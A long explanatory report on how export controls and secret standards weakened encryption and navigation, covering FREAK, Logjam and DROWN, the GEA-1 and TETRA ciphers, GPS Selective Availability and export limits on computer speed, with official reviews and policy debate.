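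The preparation took seven days for each of the two primes, with the heaviest searching done on 2,000 to 3,000 otherwise idle processor cores. After that, breaking one connection on a single server took between 34 and 206 seconds in the team's trials, with a median of 70 seconds. By the time of the revised paper, newer hardware and software had cut the preparation to about two days.

The team's March 2015 scan found 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains, and 8.4 per cent of them, roughly 45,000, accepted export Diffie-Hellman. A week's computing on Apache's prime therefore exposed about 37,000 of them. Among the 14.3 million servers with browser-trusted certificates, the paper reports in one place that 4.9 per cent accepted the mode and in others that 3.4 per cent were vulnerable. Adrian's talk also gives the lower figure. Mail servers had the problem too.

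Browser makers responded by refusing all short primes, and Google's Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman altogether. Browsers could not distinguish export primes from other short primes, so the fix also cut off servers that used short primes for reasons unrelated to export.

### DROWN

SSL 2 had been obsolete since 1996. The Internet Engineering Task Force formally banned it in 2011, and by then no up-to-date browser would use it. Many operators still left it enabled, reasoning that it could do no harm if no browser used it.

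On 1 March 2016, Nimrod Aviram and fourteen colleagues, including Heninger and Adrian, showed that a server's replies in SSL 2 could reveal information about secrets that modern browsers had sent it over TLS, if the server used the same private key for both. They called the flaw DROWN. The 40-bit export mode made the attack affordable, because graphics processors can try every 40-bit key cheaply.

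In the general form of the attack, the team needed less than eight hours and about $440 of rented computing to decrypt one out of roughly 900 connections that an eavesdropper had recorded. This form was much less efficient than FREAK and did not reveal the server's private key. On servers with a bug found in older versions of OpenSSL, the team could break a connection in under a minute on one PC, fast enough to impersonate the site to a visitor.

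About a third of HTTPS servers, 11.4 million out of 34.7 million, were vulnerable to DROWN on the day of disclosure. Seventeen per cent of all HTTPS servers accepted SSL 2 themselves. The other vulnerable servers were exposed because their operators had used the same key on another machine that did, often a mail server. The vulnerable share was 25 per cent among the million most popular domains and 22 per cent among servers with trusted certificates. Browser makers could not fix this, so operators had to find every machine that held the key and turn off SSL 2 there.

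### A year of repairs

Adrian's 2016 talk put the three flaws side by side. For servers with certificates that browsers trust, the scans gave these results:

| Flaw | Share exposed at first count | Share exposed in March 2016 | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 36.7% | 1.8% | 55 weeks |
| Logjam | 3.4% | about 1% | 10 months |
| DROWN | 22% | 16% | 25 days |

The DROWN figure looks the worst partly because it is the most recent, but operators were also slower to fix the problem. They removed only about a quarter of the exposure to DROWN in 25 days, compared with more than four-fifths of the exposure to FREAK in one week. Content delivery networks could fix most of the FREAK problem by changing their own settings, whereas fixing DROWN required thousands of administrators to identify where they had copied a key. Popular sites did better than average this time. The vulnerable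 share fell from 25 to 15 per cent among them and from 33 to 28 per cent among all HTTPS servers.

In 2019, the testing service SSL Labs estimated that 1.2 per cent of HTTPS servers were vulnerable to DROWN. The lasting harm that the cryptographers had warned of did eventually shrink to very little, but this took nearly two decades and three embarrassing discoveries. Websites are also relatively easy to repair, whereas the weakened ciphers in mobile phones and police radios, such as GEA-1 and those of the TETRA standard, are in equipment that people keep for years.

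In the FREAK result for March 2016, 1.8 per cent of about 17.5 million trusted servers, or more than 300,000 machines, still accepted a mode that had served no lawful purpose since 2000. On most of them, removing it took a one-line change to a settings file.

### How 512 bits aged

When the rules took shape, 512 bits was a weak length, but few people outside governments could have broken it. Feisty Duck, a publisher of books on TLS, describes it as "somewhat weak-ish" for the period. The first public factoring of an RSA key of that size came in 1999, a year before the United States relaxed its rules. Since then the largest number of this kind that anyone has publicly factored has grown as follows:

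| Date | Size of the number |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 512 bits |
| 2009 | 768 bits |
| 2020 | 829 bits |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits |

These numbers mostly come from a list that RSA Security published in 1991 as a public challenge with cash prizes. Cryptographers use the results to decide how long keys should be. Nadia Heninger, who also helped set the 829-bit record, told SciTechDaily that records must be set regularly to keep these recommendations up to date.

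That record stood for six years. Then Eric Lu announced the 862-bit result on X, and Cook (2026) reported it the same day in *New RSA number factored*. Lu said little about his method and credited "good old paper and pencil", which Scientific American took for a joke. The 896-bit result followed sixteen days later. In *RSA-896*, a short note that prints the two prime factors, Weis (2026) says he found them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. A GPU-year is the amount of computation one graphics processor does in a year.

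Adrian and colleagues give a formula for how the work grows with the size of the number N. It is roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By that formula, an 896-bit number takes about 250,000 times as much work as a 512-bit one, though Adrian and colleagues warn that its estimates can easily be off by a factor of ten. The increase is still tiny compared with the effect of adding the same length to a secret key, where each extra bit doubles the work. It also gives an idea of how far an individual with some spare graphics processors can now go beyond the old legal limit.

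The 2026 records came from faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which still listed 896 bits as the record on 1 December. Most websites now use 2,048-bit keys, which the site estimates are about 35 billion times as hard to break as the record. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers them out of reach of ordinary computers. Keys of 1,024 bits, the strong domestic choice in the 1990s, are by the formula only about 30 times as hard to break as the 896-bit number, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes two new methods that reduce the work further.

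The export limit was supposed to keep encryption weak enough for the NSA to break but too strong for anyone else, and cheaper computing was bound to let others break it too. Officials could have raised the limit every few years to prevent this. Judging by these scans, that would probably have left several generations of weak modes in web software instead of one.

### Did anyone use the flaws?

Nobody has publicly identified a victim of FREAK, Logjam or DROWN. DROWN's discoverers said when they announced it that they had no reason to think anyone had already exploited it. This is weak evidence about whether attacks occurred, because a successful FREAK or Logjam attack would have looked like a normal secure connection to both the visitor and the website. DROWN is easier to detect because it requires many SSL 2 connections, which an operator could find in the server's logs if the operator kept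 logs and checked them.

Criminals may not have made much use of these attacks. For FREAK and Logjam, an attacker had to be able to alter the victim's traffic, as a Wi-Fi hotspot owner or an internet provider can. A thief who wants passwords can send a fake email instead. An intelligence service seems a likelier user because it has better access to networks and more patience. It is also the least likely to be caught or to publish.

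The closest thing to evidence that such an attack was really used concerns encryption that was not weakened for export. Adrian and colleagues considered repeating their week of preparation for a 1,024-bit prime, which needs vastly more computing. They estimated that special hardware costing about $13 million could prepare one such prime in a year, when the American codebreaking budget was over $10 billion. Preparing the prime most common among websites would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18 per cent of the popular HTTPS sites. Preparing a second prime would have done the same for 66 per cent of the servers in one widely used type of virtual private network. They compared this with the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA in 2013, which describe the agency decrypting private-network traffic on a large scale. The procedure in those documents needed the same material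 as an attack on Diffie-Hellman would.

They concluded that the documents were consistent with such an attack, but noted that the NSA might have had other means, such as software planted in routers. If the NSA did use this attack, the most important real-world eavesdropping of this type relied on a prime that engineers had published in 1998 as an ordinary strong choice, not because of any export rule.

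Millions of servers accepted keys that could be broken for very little money. This exposed Americans too, although the export rules were never meant to weaken their encryption. Vendors also had to repair most of the world's browsers, whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws.

### Bad code or bad rules

A commenter on Green's post agreed that weakening encryption is a bad idea but thought he had blamed the wrong party. The commenter argued that FREAK was mainly a mistake in browsers, which accepted a kind of key they had never requested, and in servers, which used temporary keys for too long. Servers kept the weak modes for people whose old browsers supported nothing better, and government websites in particular have to serve everybody. LWN, a Linux news site, also pointed out that the browser knew which kind of key it had requested and should have rejected the other.

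The tests by Beurdouche and colleagues give this argument some support. Most of the flaws they found were unrelated to export modes. Some libraries, for example, let a server skip the step in which it proves its identity. Programmers had made errors when combining many separately correct modes into one program, and they would have made some of those errors even if the United States had never restricted encryption.

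Adrian replies that FREAK needed both the faulty code and the weak mode. Without the 512-bit keys, the bug would have given an attacker nothing easy to break. SSL 3 was developed while the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was challenging the export controls in court, and Adrian says that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted them by then. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that the controls were the larger cause, since removing the bug would also have prevented FREAK.

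Logjam is the better test because the browsers were following the standard. The standard's designers still made a mistake by letting the server sign its prime without signing the name of the mode. But the mistake was harmful mainly because the standard contained a mode with primes that were too short, which the designers had included to satisfy American law. They bear some responsibility for keeping it so long. Adrian asks why a 1999 standard included export modes at all, when the regulations were already being phased out.

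Export rules were only partly to blame for DROWN. SSL 2 had other serious defects and should have been retired regardless of those rules. But the general attack relied on SSL 2's 40-bit export mode, and the discoverers traced the OpenSSL bug behind the one-minute version to the complexity that export-grade encryption had added.

Adrian and colleagues describe this more generally as technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts and leftovers that make later work harder. Each extra mode means more code, more combinations to test and more settings to misunderstand, and these problems outlast the reason for the mode. That seems right, but export rules were not the only source of such debt. The 1,024-bit prime from 1998 was still the first choice on two-thirds of the VPN servers that the team sampled in 2015, because people rarely change settings that work.

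An ordinary encryption mode starts out strong, and its users get years of warning as factoring records approach its key size. The export modes had no such margin, because their designers had to make them breakable from the first day. The blame is probably most fairly divided between the operators and programmers, who would have left old modes in place in any case, and the export rules, which ensured that some of those modes were dangerous.

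Adrian also concluded that governments can't hand out encryption by nationality, because internet traffic goes everywhere and one delivery network serves customers from many countries. On 10 March 2015, a week after the FREAK announcement, the Michigan team's list of popular sites that still accepted export keys included those of the United States Senate and the Chinese state bank ICBC.

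## Case reports on weakened phone and radio encryption

Customers could look up how strong an export-grade browser's encryption was, because the key lengths were public. In the same decade, European engineers weakened two ciphers, or encryption methods, whose strength buyers could not look up. One protected early mobile internet traffic, and the other protected the two-way radios of police forces, railways and power companies. Both came from the Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE), a committee of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which writes standards for phones and radios.

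### GEA-1 and a million random ciphers

In the early 2000s many people first used the internet on a phone through GPRS, which added data to second-generation mobile networks. The phone and the base station encrypted this traffic with a secret cipher, initially GEA-1, which the committee SAGE designed in 1998. According to the committee's report, as described in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021), the cipher had to take a 64-bit key, be "generally exportable" and be as strong as that allowed. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it. They concluded that the cipher could be exported under European rules and gave adequate protection against eavesdropping, but the design requirements gave no figure for how strong an exportable cipher could be.

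Beierle and colleagues got the design from a source who wanted to stay anonymous, and checked it against commercial phones. GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits, and combines their contents into the stream of bits that scrambles the data. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers hold 64 bits between them, so they should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but they have only 2⁴⁰. Each register looks sound on its own, and the weakness appears only when those two are examined together.

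That makes the effective key length 40 bits. On a cluster of four 64-core processors, the team took an average of 25 minutes to recover the cipher's starting state, from which the key can be computed. The attack first required half an hour of preparation, which an attacker has to do only once.

Designers do make mistakes, so the team tested how often such a weakness arises by accident. They kept the structure of the two registers and replaced the rules by which their contents change with randomly chosen ones, a million times over. For each random design they worked out how many of the 64 bits went missing:

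| Bits lost | Random designs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 998,027 |
| 5 | 1,490 |
| 6 | 366 |
| 7 | 86 |
| 8 | 26 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

GEA-1 loses 24 bits. In the table, each additional bit of loss is roughly four times rarer than the last. If that pattern continued, a random design would be as weak as GEA-1 about once in 200 trillion tries. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but even if the odds fell much more slowly, an accident would be very hard to believe.

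The experiment is good evidence that the weakness was deliberate, but the evidence for a motive is more circumstantial. SAGE had to make the cipher exportable, and a French decree of 1998 relaxed the rules for encryption that an attacker could break in 2⁴⁰ trials, a striking match with the cipher's strength. But the decree relaxed those rules for using and importing such products, not for exporting them, and it also freed civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, whatever their key length. Beierle and colleagues suggest only that 40 bits may have been the barrier.

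The successor cipher, GEA-2, supports them. ETSI produced it about a year later, after governments had eased the export rules, and it lacks the flaw. It still falls short of its advertised 64 bits, but this looks like an ordinary imperfection. The team's attack on GEA-2 takes about 2⁴⁵ steps, needs far more known text, and would have kept the same cluster busy for about four months.

### Phones that ignored the ban

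Nohl and Melette broke GPRS encryption on stage in 2011 in under fifteen minutes, but did not publish the details. ETSI barred phone makers from including GEA-1 in 2013. Beierle and colleagues then tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including the iPhone 8 and the Samsung Galaxy S9, with radio chips from five manufacturers, and found that all six still accepted GEA-1.

This may matter less than it seems. In a survey of 100 mobile operators that the team cites, none gave GEA-1 first preference, four preferred GEA-2, and 58 preferred the stronger GEA-3. The other 38 preferred no encryption, so the strength of the cipher hardly mattered on their networks.

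Phones' leftover support for GEA-1 exposed some people whose operators used stronger encryption. An attacker with a fake base station could make a phone switch to GEA-1 and, if the operator still used an old authentication method, recover the key to an earlier conversation protected by GEA-3. This downgrade attack resembles those on web servers. It is less useful now because most websites encrypt their own traffic, so the attacker learns only things like the names of the sites someone visits. In the early 2000s few websites did so, and an eavesdropper near a phone on a GEA-1 network could have read nearly everything.

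The ban on GEA-1 began to have an effect only after researchers checked whether phones complied. After they reported their findings, the industry's certification body added two tests to detect phones that still support GEA-1, and the tests came into use in January 2021. ETSI has since decided that phones should drop GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*.

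### TETRA: an 80-bit key cut to 32

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a radio standard that ETSI adopted in 1995. Police forces in most of the world outside the United States use it, as do armies, airports and ports. Utilities also use it to send commands to pipelines and electricity grids. ETSI published most of the standard but disclosed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement.

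*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), by three researchers at the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, was the first independent study of those ciphers. The researchers recovered three of the original four from a radio on general sale. One of the three, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before encrypting, so an average of 281 trillion different 80-bit keys reduce to the same 32 bits. The researchers could find those 32 bits in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. Even the 40-bit keys of export-grade browsers gave an attacker 256 times as many possibilities to try.

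Proving that TEA1 was weakened on purpose did not require comparing it with a million random designs, as it had for GEA-1. The compression step is visible in the specification and has no other evident purpose. GEA-1's designers hid their weakness in the mathematics, whereas concealing TEA1's weakness depended on nobody outside the agreement reading the design.

The study also found a protocol flaw, unrelated to export, that let an attacker with a fake base station recover traffic under any of the ciphers. The researchers say others could have found it without knowing the ciphers, and suspect that the ciphers' secrecy discouraged them from looking.

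Alich, Askeland and colleagues, in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, describe the whole family, including the three ciphers that ETSI added in 2022:

| Cipher | Intended users | Key length | Effective key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial users worldwide | 80 bits | 32 bits |
| TEA2 | Police, emergency services and armed forces in Europe | 80 bits | about 80 bits |
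| TEA3 | Similar users outside Europe, with export approval | 80 bits | about 80 bits |
| TEA4 | Commercial users, though few adopted it | 80 bits | 56 bits |
| TEA5 | Successor to TEA2 | 192 bits | no cut reported |
| TEA6 | Successor to TEA3 | 192 bits | about 183 bits |
| TEA7 | Successor to TEA1 and TEA4 | 192 bits | 56 bits |

### ETSI's defence

In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter put the findings to Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA. He said TEA1's designers had to meet export controls, and "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". (Entropy here means effective key length.) Given the choice, ETSI would have preferred the strongest key possible.

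He also argued that customers had better options, since European police could use TEA2 and approved foreign forces could use TEA3. Anyone with serious secrets, he said, should add end-to-end encryption, as British users do. He thought each customer had to judge whether the radios were secure enough, and that people should have realized from the existence of several ciphers that some were weaker.

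Zetter replied that customers couldn't judge a risk nobody had told them about. The key was advertised as 80 bits long. A manufacturer would offer a pipeline company only the radios it was allowed to buy, so the company might never learn of other ciphers. Murgatroyd agreed that it was difficult for customers to judge the risk when the algorithm was secret. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the manufacturers knew about the reduction and could have told their customers how to protect themselves. That leaves the duty to warn customers with firms that have little reason to do so.

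Also, many who might have wanted the stronger versions could not get them. European police forces had paid for TEA2 and kept it for themselves. Murgatroyd recalled western European companies that tried to sell TEA3 abroad, failed to get permission and had to sell TEA1 instead. Zetter pointed out that infrastructure operators rarely have the money for end-to-end encryption.

His argument about age is probably the weakest. He said he could "only assume" that 32 bits had been enough to resist a search of all the keys 25 years earlier. A machine testing 50,000 keys a second would have tried them all in a day, and a police force or spy agency in the late 1990s could surely have found one.

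ETSI has always rejected the word "backdoor". In 2023 its spokeswoman said that export regulations determined the strength of the encryption. *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* (2023), on Schneier on Security, called this "the very definition of a backdoor". Alich and colleagues consider the term debatable, since the weakness is plain to anyone who has the design. They argue more convincingly that a cipher with an openly declared 32-bit key would have satisfied the export rules just as well, so the rules can explain why TEA1 was weak but not why an 80-bit key disguised the weakness.

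### What the secrecy was for

Murgatroyd's account of who knew about the reduction is patchy. Some members of SAGE worked for governments, and he said the ciphers were designed "with some assistance from some government authorities". The ETSI group that ran the TETRA project learned of the reduction only when SAGE delivered the finished software. When Zetter asked why nobody had told customers, Murgatroyd answered "why not indeed?" and then said the algorithms were private.

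Concealment makes sense if part of the purpose was to let European governments listen to foreign users, because a foreign ministry that knew its radios had 32-bit keys would have added its own encryption or bought something else. Nobody at ETSI has confirmed such a purpose, and a commercial motive would also explain the silence, since a radio with a declared 32-bit key would have been hard to sell to a police force.

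Weakened encryption is easy to conceal because scrambled speech looks equally random whether the effective key length is 80 bits or 32. By contrast, a customer who doubts a chip's speed can time it.

The secrecy also hurt ETSI, because people came to suspect ciphers that nobody had weakened. TEA3 contains a substitution table in which two inputs give the same output. Meijer and colleagues noticed this odd choice but did not feel able to assess it. One cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected somebody to publish an attack within a year. Murgatroyd had asked the British government's cryptographers, who told him it was harmless, but Zetter observed that they would say so even if it were not.

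Alich and colleagues later examined TEA3 in depth. They also found that the part of the cipher holding the key splits into two halves and repeats itself after about 2⁴⁰ steps, where 2⁸⁰ was possible. They could not turn either oddity into a practical attack, so the cryptographer's prediction has not come true so far. TEA3 shows the risk of inferring intent from an oddity alone. Beierle and colleagues could infer intent for GEA-1 because they had measured how rare its flaw was.

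Other radio makers did not need secret ciphers. Project 25, the North American counterpart to TETRA, supports public ones such as AES, the standard cipher for most modern encryption. Murgatroyd said that ETSI kept its algorithms private on the "strong recommendation" of governments. He conceded that ETSI could publish them on its own authority and said he did not know why it hadn't.

### The replacements

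Midnight Blue found the TETRA vulnerabilities in 2020 and reported them to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that December, according to Crypto Museum, a Dutch site on the history of encryption equipment. The findings were not published until July 2023, to give emergency services and suppliers time to repair their radios. ETSI released TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7 in October 2022, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*.

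Those ciphers were secret too, and in the 2023 interview Murgatroyd doubted that this would change quickly. But ETSI published the designs in 2024, which allowed Alich and colleagues to establish that TEA7 takes a 192-bit key but has an effective key length of 56 bits. The designers reduced the effective length with a substitution table that turns many different keys into the same one.

Searching all 56-bit keys takes 16.8 million times as long as searching all 32-bit keys. That should stop a hobbyist with a laptop, but a thousand machines that each test a billion keys a second would need only 20 hours. The industrial customers who had TEA1 are therefore moving to a cipher that a government can still break, though this time buyers can learn of the weakness from the specification.

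In 2023, ETSI advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's radio encrypts speech that only the recipient's radio can decrypt. Two years later, Midnight Blue analysed one such product in a radio made by the British company Sepura. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reported that the product starts with a 128-bit AES key and cuts it to 56 bits. ETSI does not fully standardise these add-ons and several incompatible ones exist, so the finding does not show that all of them are weakened. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) quotes a press report that it is unclear who uses this version or whether any of its users know about the shortened key. Customers for this kind of encryption include special forces and intelligence agencies.

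TEA4, TEA7 and the end-to-end encryption option all have 56-bit security. Their designers were probably following the same export limit, and Murgatroyd named the Wassenaar Arrangement among the rules that constrained the TEA ciphers.

### Who ended up with the weak version

TEA1 was nominally for users Europe did not fully trust. Police forces and armies in countries that the European Union did not consider friendly, such as Iran, could get nothing better, according to the press article *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*. But the same cipher was also supplied to civilian industry everywhere, and American pipelines, railways and electricity grids use it. Midnight Blue's researchers also traced its spread throughout Europe in a 2023 talk at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

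Sorting buyers by type of organisation gave an American power company the same 32-bit protection as the Iranian police, even though the company was not a likely enemy of Europe. The designers may have assumed that nobody would want to attack a power company's radios. Murgatroyd came close to admitting this when he said that the world had changed in the last couple of years and attacks on pipelines were now possible.

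The weak cipher also put users of the strong ones at risk. Networks that support several TEA ciphers use the same shared key for all of them. An attacker who recovers that key through TEA1 can then decrypt or insert messages on TEA2 or TEA3, as The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) explained. Similarly, in DROWN, an obsolete mode exposed a key that a modern one relied on. A European police force could have bought the best cipher on offer and lost its protection because the network also carried a contractor's TEA1 radios.

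The Next Web reported in 2026 that many operators had not answered Midnight Blue's warnings. Utilities keep radios for years, and a new cipher cannot be used until both the radios and the base stations have it.

### Whether anyone listened

Murgatroyd told Zetter that ETSI knew of no attacks on TETRA. She answered that an intelligence agency would not announce one, and he accepted that. FREAK and Logjam required an attacker to interfere with a connection, but someone who breaks TEA1 or GEA-1 only needs a receiver within range, and the network cannot detect it. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of reports about how much eavesdropping took place.

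For the same reason, nobody without access to the agencies' files can tell whether the weakening served its purpose. If European services read the radio traffic of unfriendly police forces for 25 years, they may think that justified leaving some power companies exposed, but if they rarely read it, the weakening did little good to offset the harm.

An incident in Taiwan initially seems to provide the missing evidence. On 5 April 2026, a false alarm on the high-speed railway's TETRA network brought four trains to an emergency stop. Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a university student in October. The Next Web presented the incident as the result of ignoring the 2023 warnings.

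The details do not support that. heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* reported that it was not known whether he had used the TEA1 weakness, although police said he had eavesdropped on the railway's radio and decrypted some of its settings. The indictment describes a simpler method. According to 張 (2026), in *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, a friend gave the student a radio and a full set of network settings, and the student sent the alarm out of curiosity about radio technology. The delays totaled 48 minutes.

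Midnight Blue published an analysis of the case in the autumn. According to the summary in OffSeq's *A primer on TETRA mission-critical radio network authentication flaws* (2026), a TETRA network does not verify individual messages, and a radio arriving from a neighbouring cell does not have to prove its identity again. These are faults in the protocol, and a network using a full 80-bit cipher would have them too. The incident therefore belongs with the web software bugs that were unrelated to export modes.

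The Taiwanese case weakens one part of ETSI's defence. Murgatroyd had told Zetter that decrypting messages was very different from sending false ones, which would take a fake base station. The student stopped four trains with a single handheld radio. Prosecutors have asked for a two-year prison sentence.

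## Official reviews of degraded GPS, computers and encryption

Reviewers working for Congress could question the agencies that ran the restrictions, and some could read classified files, so they had a better chance than ETSI's critics of learning whether weakening a product had helped the government responsible. Between 1995 and 2002 they examined the degraded GPS signal, the limits on computer speed and the short keys of export-grade encryption. They explained well how buyers got around each limit but learned little about what the limits had prevented.

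### How the military blurred GPS

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to work out its distance from the satellite, and with four satellites it can calculate where it is and correct its own clock. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes the calculated distance wrong by 30 metres. Under Selective Availability, the American military made the satellites' clocks wander slightly and unpredictably, and only military receivers with the right keys could remove the error.

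Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the practice served its purpose, and the academy gave the job to a committee of its operating arm, the National Research Council. In the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the committee put the accuracy of an ordinary civilian receiver at 100 metres with the blurring and about 30 metres without it. Military receivers were accurate to 21 metres. (A receiver stays within each of these distances 95 per cent of the time.)

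The military began blurring civilian GPS signals in March 1990, according to Spirent's *Selective Availability*, a blog post from a maker of GPS test equipment. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, starting the first war in which the blurring might have mattered, and the United States sent troops to a desert with few landmarks. The army had 500 demonstration receivers at that point, according to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*. The Defense Department bought more than 10,000 civilian receivers from Trimble and other makers, and some soldiers bought their own.

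American troops were carrying civilian GPS receivers, which could not remove the deliberate error, so the government turned it off. Spirent dates the suspension from August 1990 to July 1991, and the National Research Council also gives the shortage of military receivers as the reason. During the fighting, American troops received the signal without the added error, but so did any Iraqi with a civilian set. The government had intended the error to affect the enemy and not its own forces, but it also affected American troops who were using civilian receivers.

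GPS was still scarce in that war. Only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in the army's VII Corps had a GPS receiver, and the 16 satellites then in orbit gave full three-dimensional positions in the Gulf for 18 hours a day.

### Cancelling the error from the ground

Anyone with a fixed receiver and a radio transmitter could cancel the blurring. Suppose a ground station calculates from its surveyed position that a certain satellite should be 21,000,000 metres away, but the signal gives 21,000,060. The station broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres for that satellite, and a ship 50 kilometres away subtracts 60 metres from its own measurement.

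This works because every receiver listening to that satellite at that moment gets the same clock error. One station can serve a whole region if it sends new corrections often enough to keep up with the changing error. The method, called differential GPS, also removes most of the natural error that the atmosphere causes, so a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than an uncorrected one with no deliberate error in its signal.

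By the mid-1990s the American government was building such systems itself. The Coast Guard had one for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was planning another for aircraft, with 24 ground stations and satellites to relay the corrections across the country. Weeden (2025), a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government, points out that one federal agency was running a programme to undo another's. The Defense Department regarded the aviation system as a threat to national security.

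Defence officials gave the committee two reasons for keeping the blurring. They thought an enemy would use the uncorrected civilian signal, because correcting it took more effort and skill. They also expected to be able to jam or destroy local correction stations in wartime. The committee answered that an enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also run a differential correction system and make it hard to find. An enemy could also use Russia's GLONASS satellites, which had no blurring.

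The committee also argued that a weapon accurate to 100 metres can already do a great deal of damage, so the United States would want to jam the civilian signal in a war zone whether or not it was degraded, and jamming would counter the corrections too. This seems right for large targets such as airfields, but the committee conceded that 30-metre accuracy would help an enemy hit small, valuable ones.

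Jamming could also hinder the side that did it, because American military receivers had trouble finding their encrypted signal when the civilian one was missing. The committee urged the Defense Department to buy receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly, and thought the forces could learn to work under jamming in less than three years. It recommended setting the blurring to zero immediately and, after three years, giving up the power to restore it.

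Meanwhile, the degraded GPS signal had been causing problems for civilians. Car navigation needed a correction service to reach the required accuracy of 5 to 20 metres. GPS was already accurate enough for telephone companies' timing needs, but many hesitated to rely on it, partly because the military was tampering with the signal.

### Turning it off

President Clinton's administration moved more slowly. After nearly a year of argument between agencies, it announced in March 1996 that it would stop degrading civilian GPS signals within ten years. It did so after four. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said on 1 May that the degradation would end at midnight. He cited threat assessments that predicted "minimal impact on national security", and added that the military had shown it could deny GPS to an enemy within a chosen region.

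The gain in accuracy depends on who was measuring and how:

| Source | With blurring | Without |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council's estimate, 1995 | 100 m | about 30 m |
| Official forecast, 2000 | 100 m | 20 m |
| Measured at Erlanger, Kentucky, on 1 and 3 May 2000 | 45.0 m | 6.3 m |

*Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a government web page, gives the forecast, and another such page, *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, gives the measurements. At Erlanger, the National Geodetic Survey, which maintains the country's reference points, used an expensive receiver that compared two frequencies to remove the delay from the upper atmosphere. A hiker's receiver would have been less accurate. The sevenfold improvement at Erlanger is still evidence of how much the blurring had reduced accuracy, and stations from Antarctica to Wuhan recorded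 the error vanishing within a minute or two.

Few people had expected the United States to stop blurring GPS so soon, and people in the industry guessed at the motive. In July 2000, Aviation Today listed theories that the United States wanted to discourage Europe from building its own system, strengthen its position at a conference on radio frequencies in Istanbul, or help Vice President Gore's election campaign. The magazine noted that people speculating online had overlooked a more ordinary explanation, that the military had studied the matter and no longer needed the blurring.

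The committee had hoped in 1995 that ending the practice might prevent rival systems, but the European Union started its Galileo programme in 1999. Weeden traces Galileo to a wish for independence that went back to the 1980s, when Washington blocked European participation in GPS. Weeden says later American attempts to dissuade the Europeans only strengthened their support for Galileo. The degraded signal was probably a minor grievance compared with a foreign military's control of GPS.

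The Pentagon also kept the right to degrade the signal again, so makers of aircraft equipment had to keep complicated software for cancelling an error that no longer existed, with no live signal to test it on. That lasted until 18 September 2007, when President Bush accepted the Defense Department's advice to stop buying satellites that could degrade the signal. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that the next generation, GPS III, would not have this feature.

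Regional jamming has also had drawbacks. Weeden argues that the Defense Department had a reason not to protect civilian signals because it wanted to be able to jam them. In 2024, jamming and false signals disrupted more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near war zones. Weeden adds that American export controls still restrict the sale of commercial receivers with well-known protections against such attacks, so some foreign buyers still get more vulnerable receivers.

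### A speed limit for computers

The government controlled the GPS satellites, so it could stop degrading their signals everywhere at once. Competing firms made the computers and improved them every few months, so the government had to keep updating its export rules.

Those rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in the first, needed no licences, while sales to Iran, Iraq or Libya, in the fourth, were practically impossible. The argument was mostly about the third tier of some fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. An American firm could sell civilian buyers there any computer up to a certain speed without a licence:

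| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Shortly before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit doubled about every 15 months on average, and it had already risen sharply before the period the table covers. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes how the Clinton administration raised the official supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, after heavy lobbying by the industry. Office workstations had begun to reach the old threshold.

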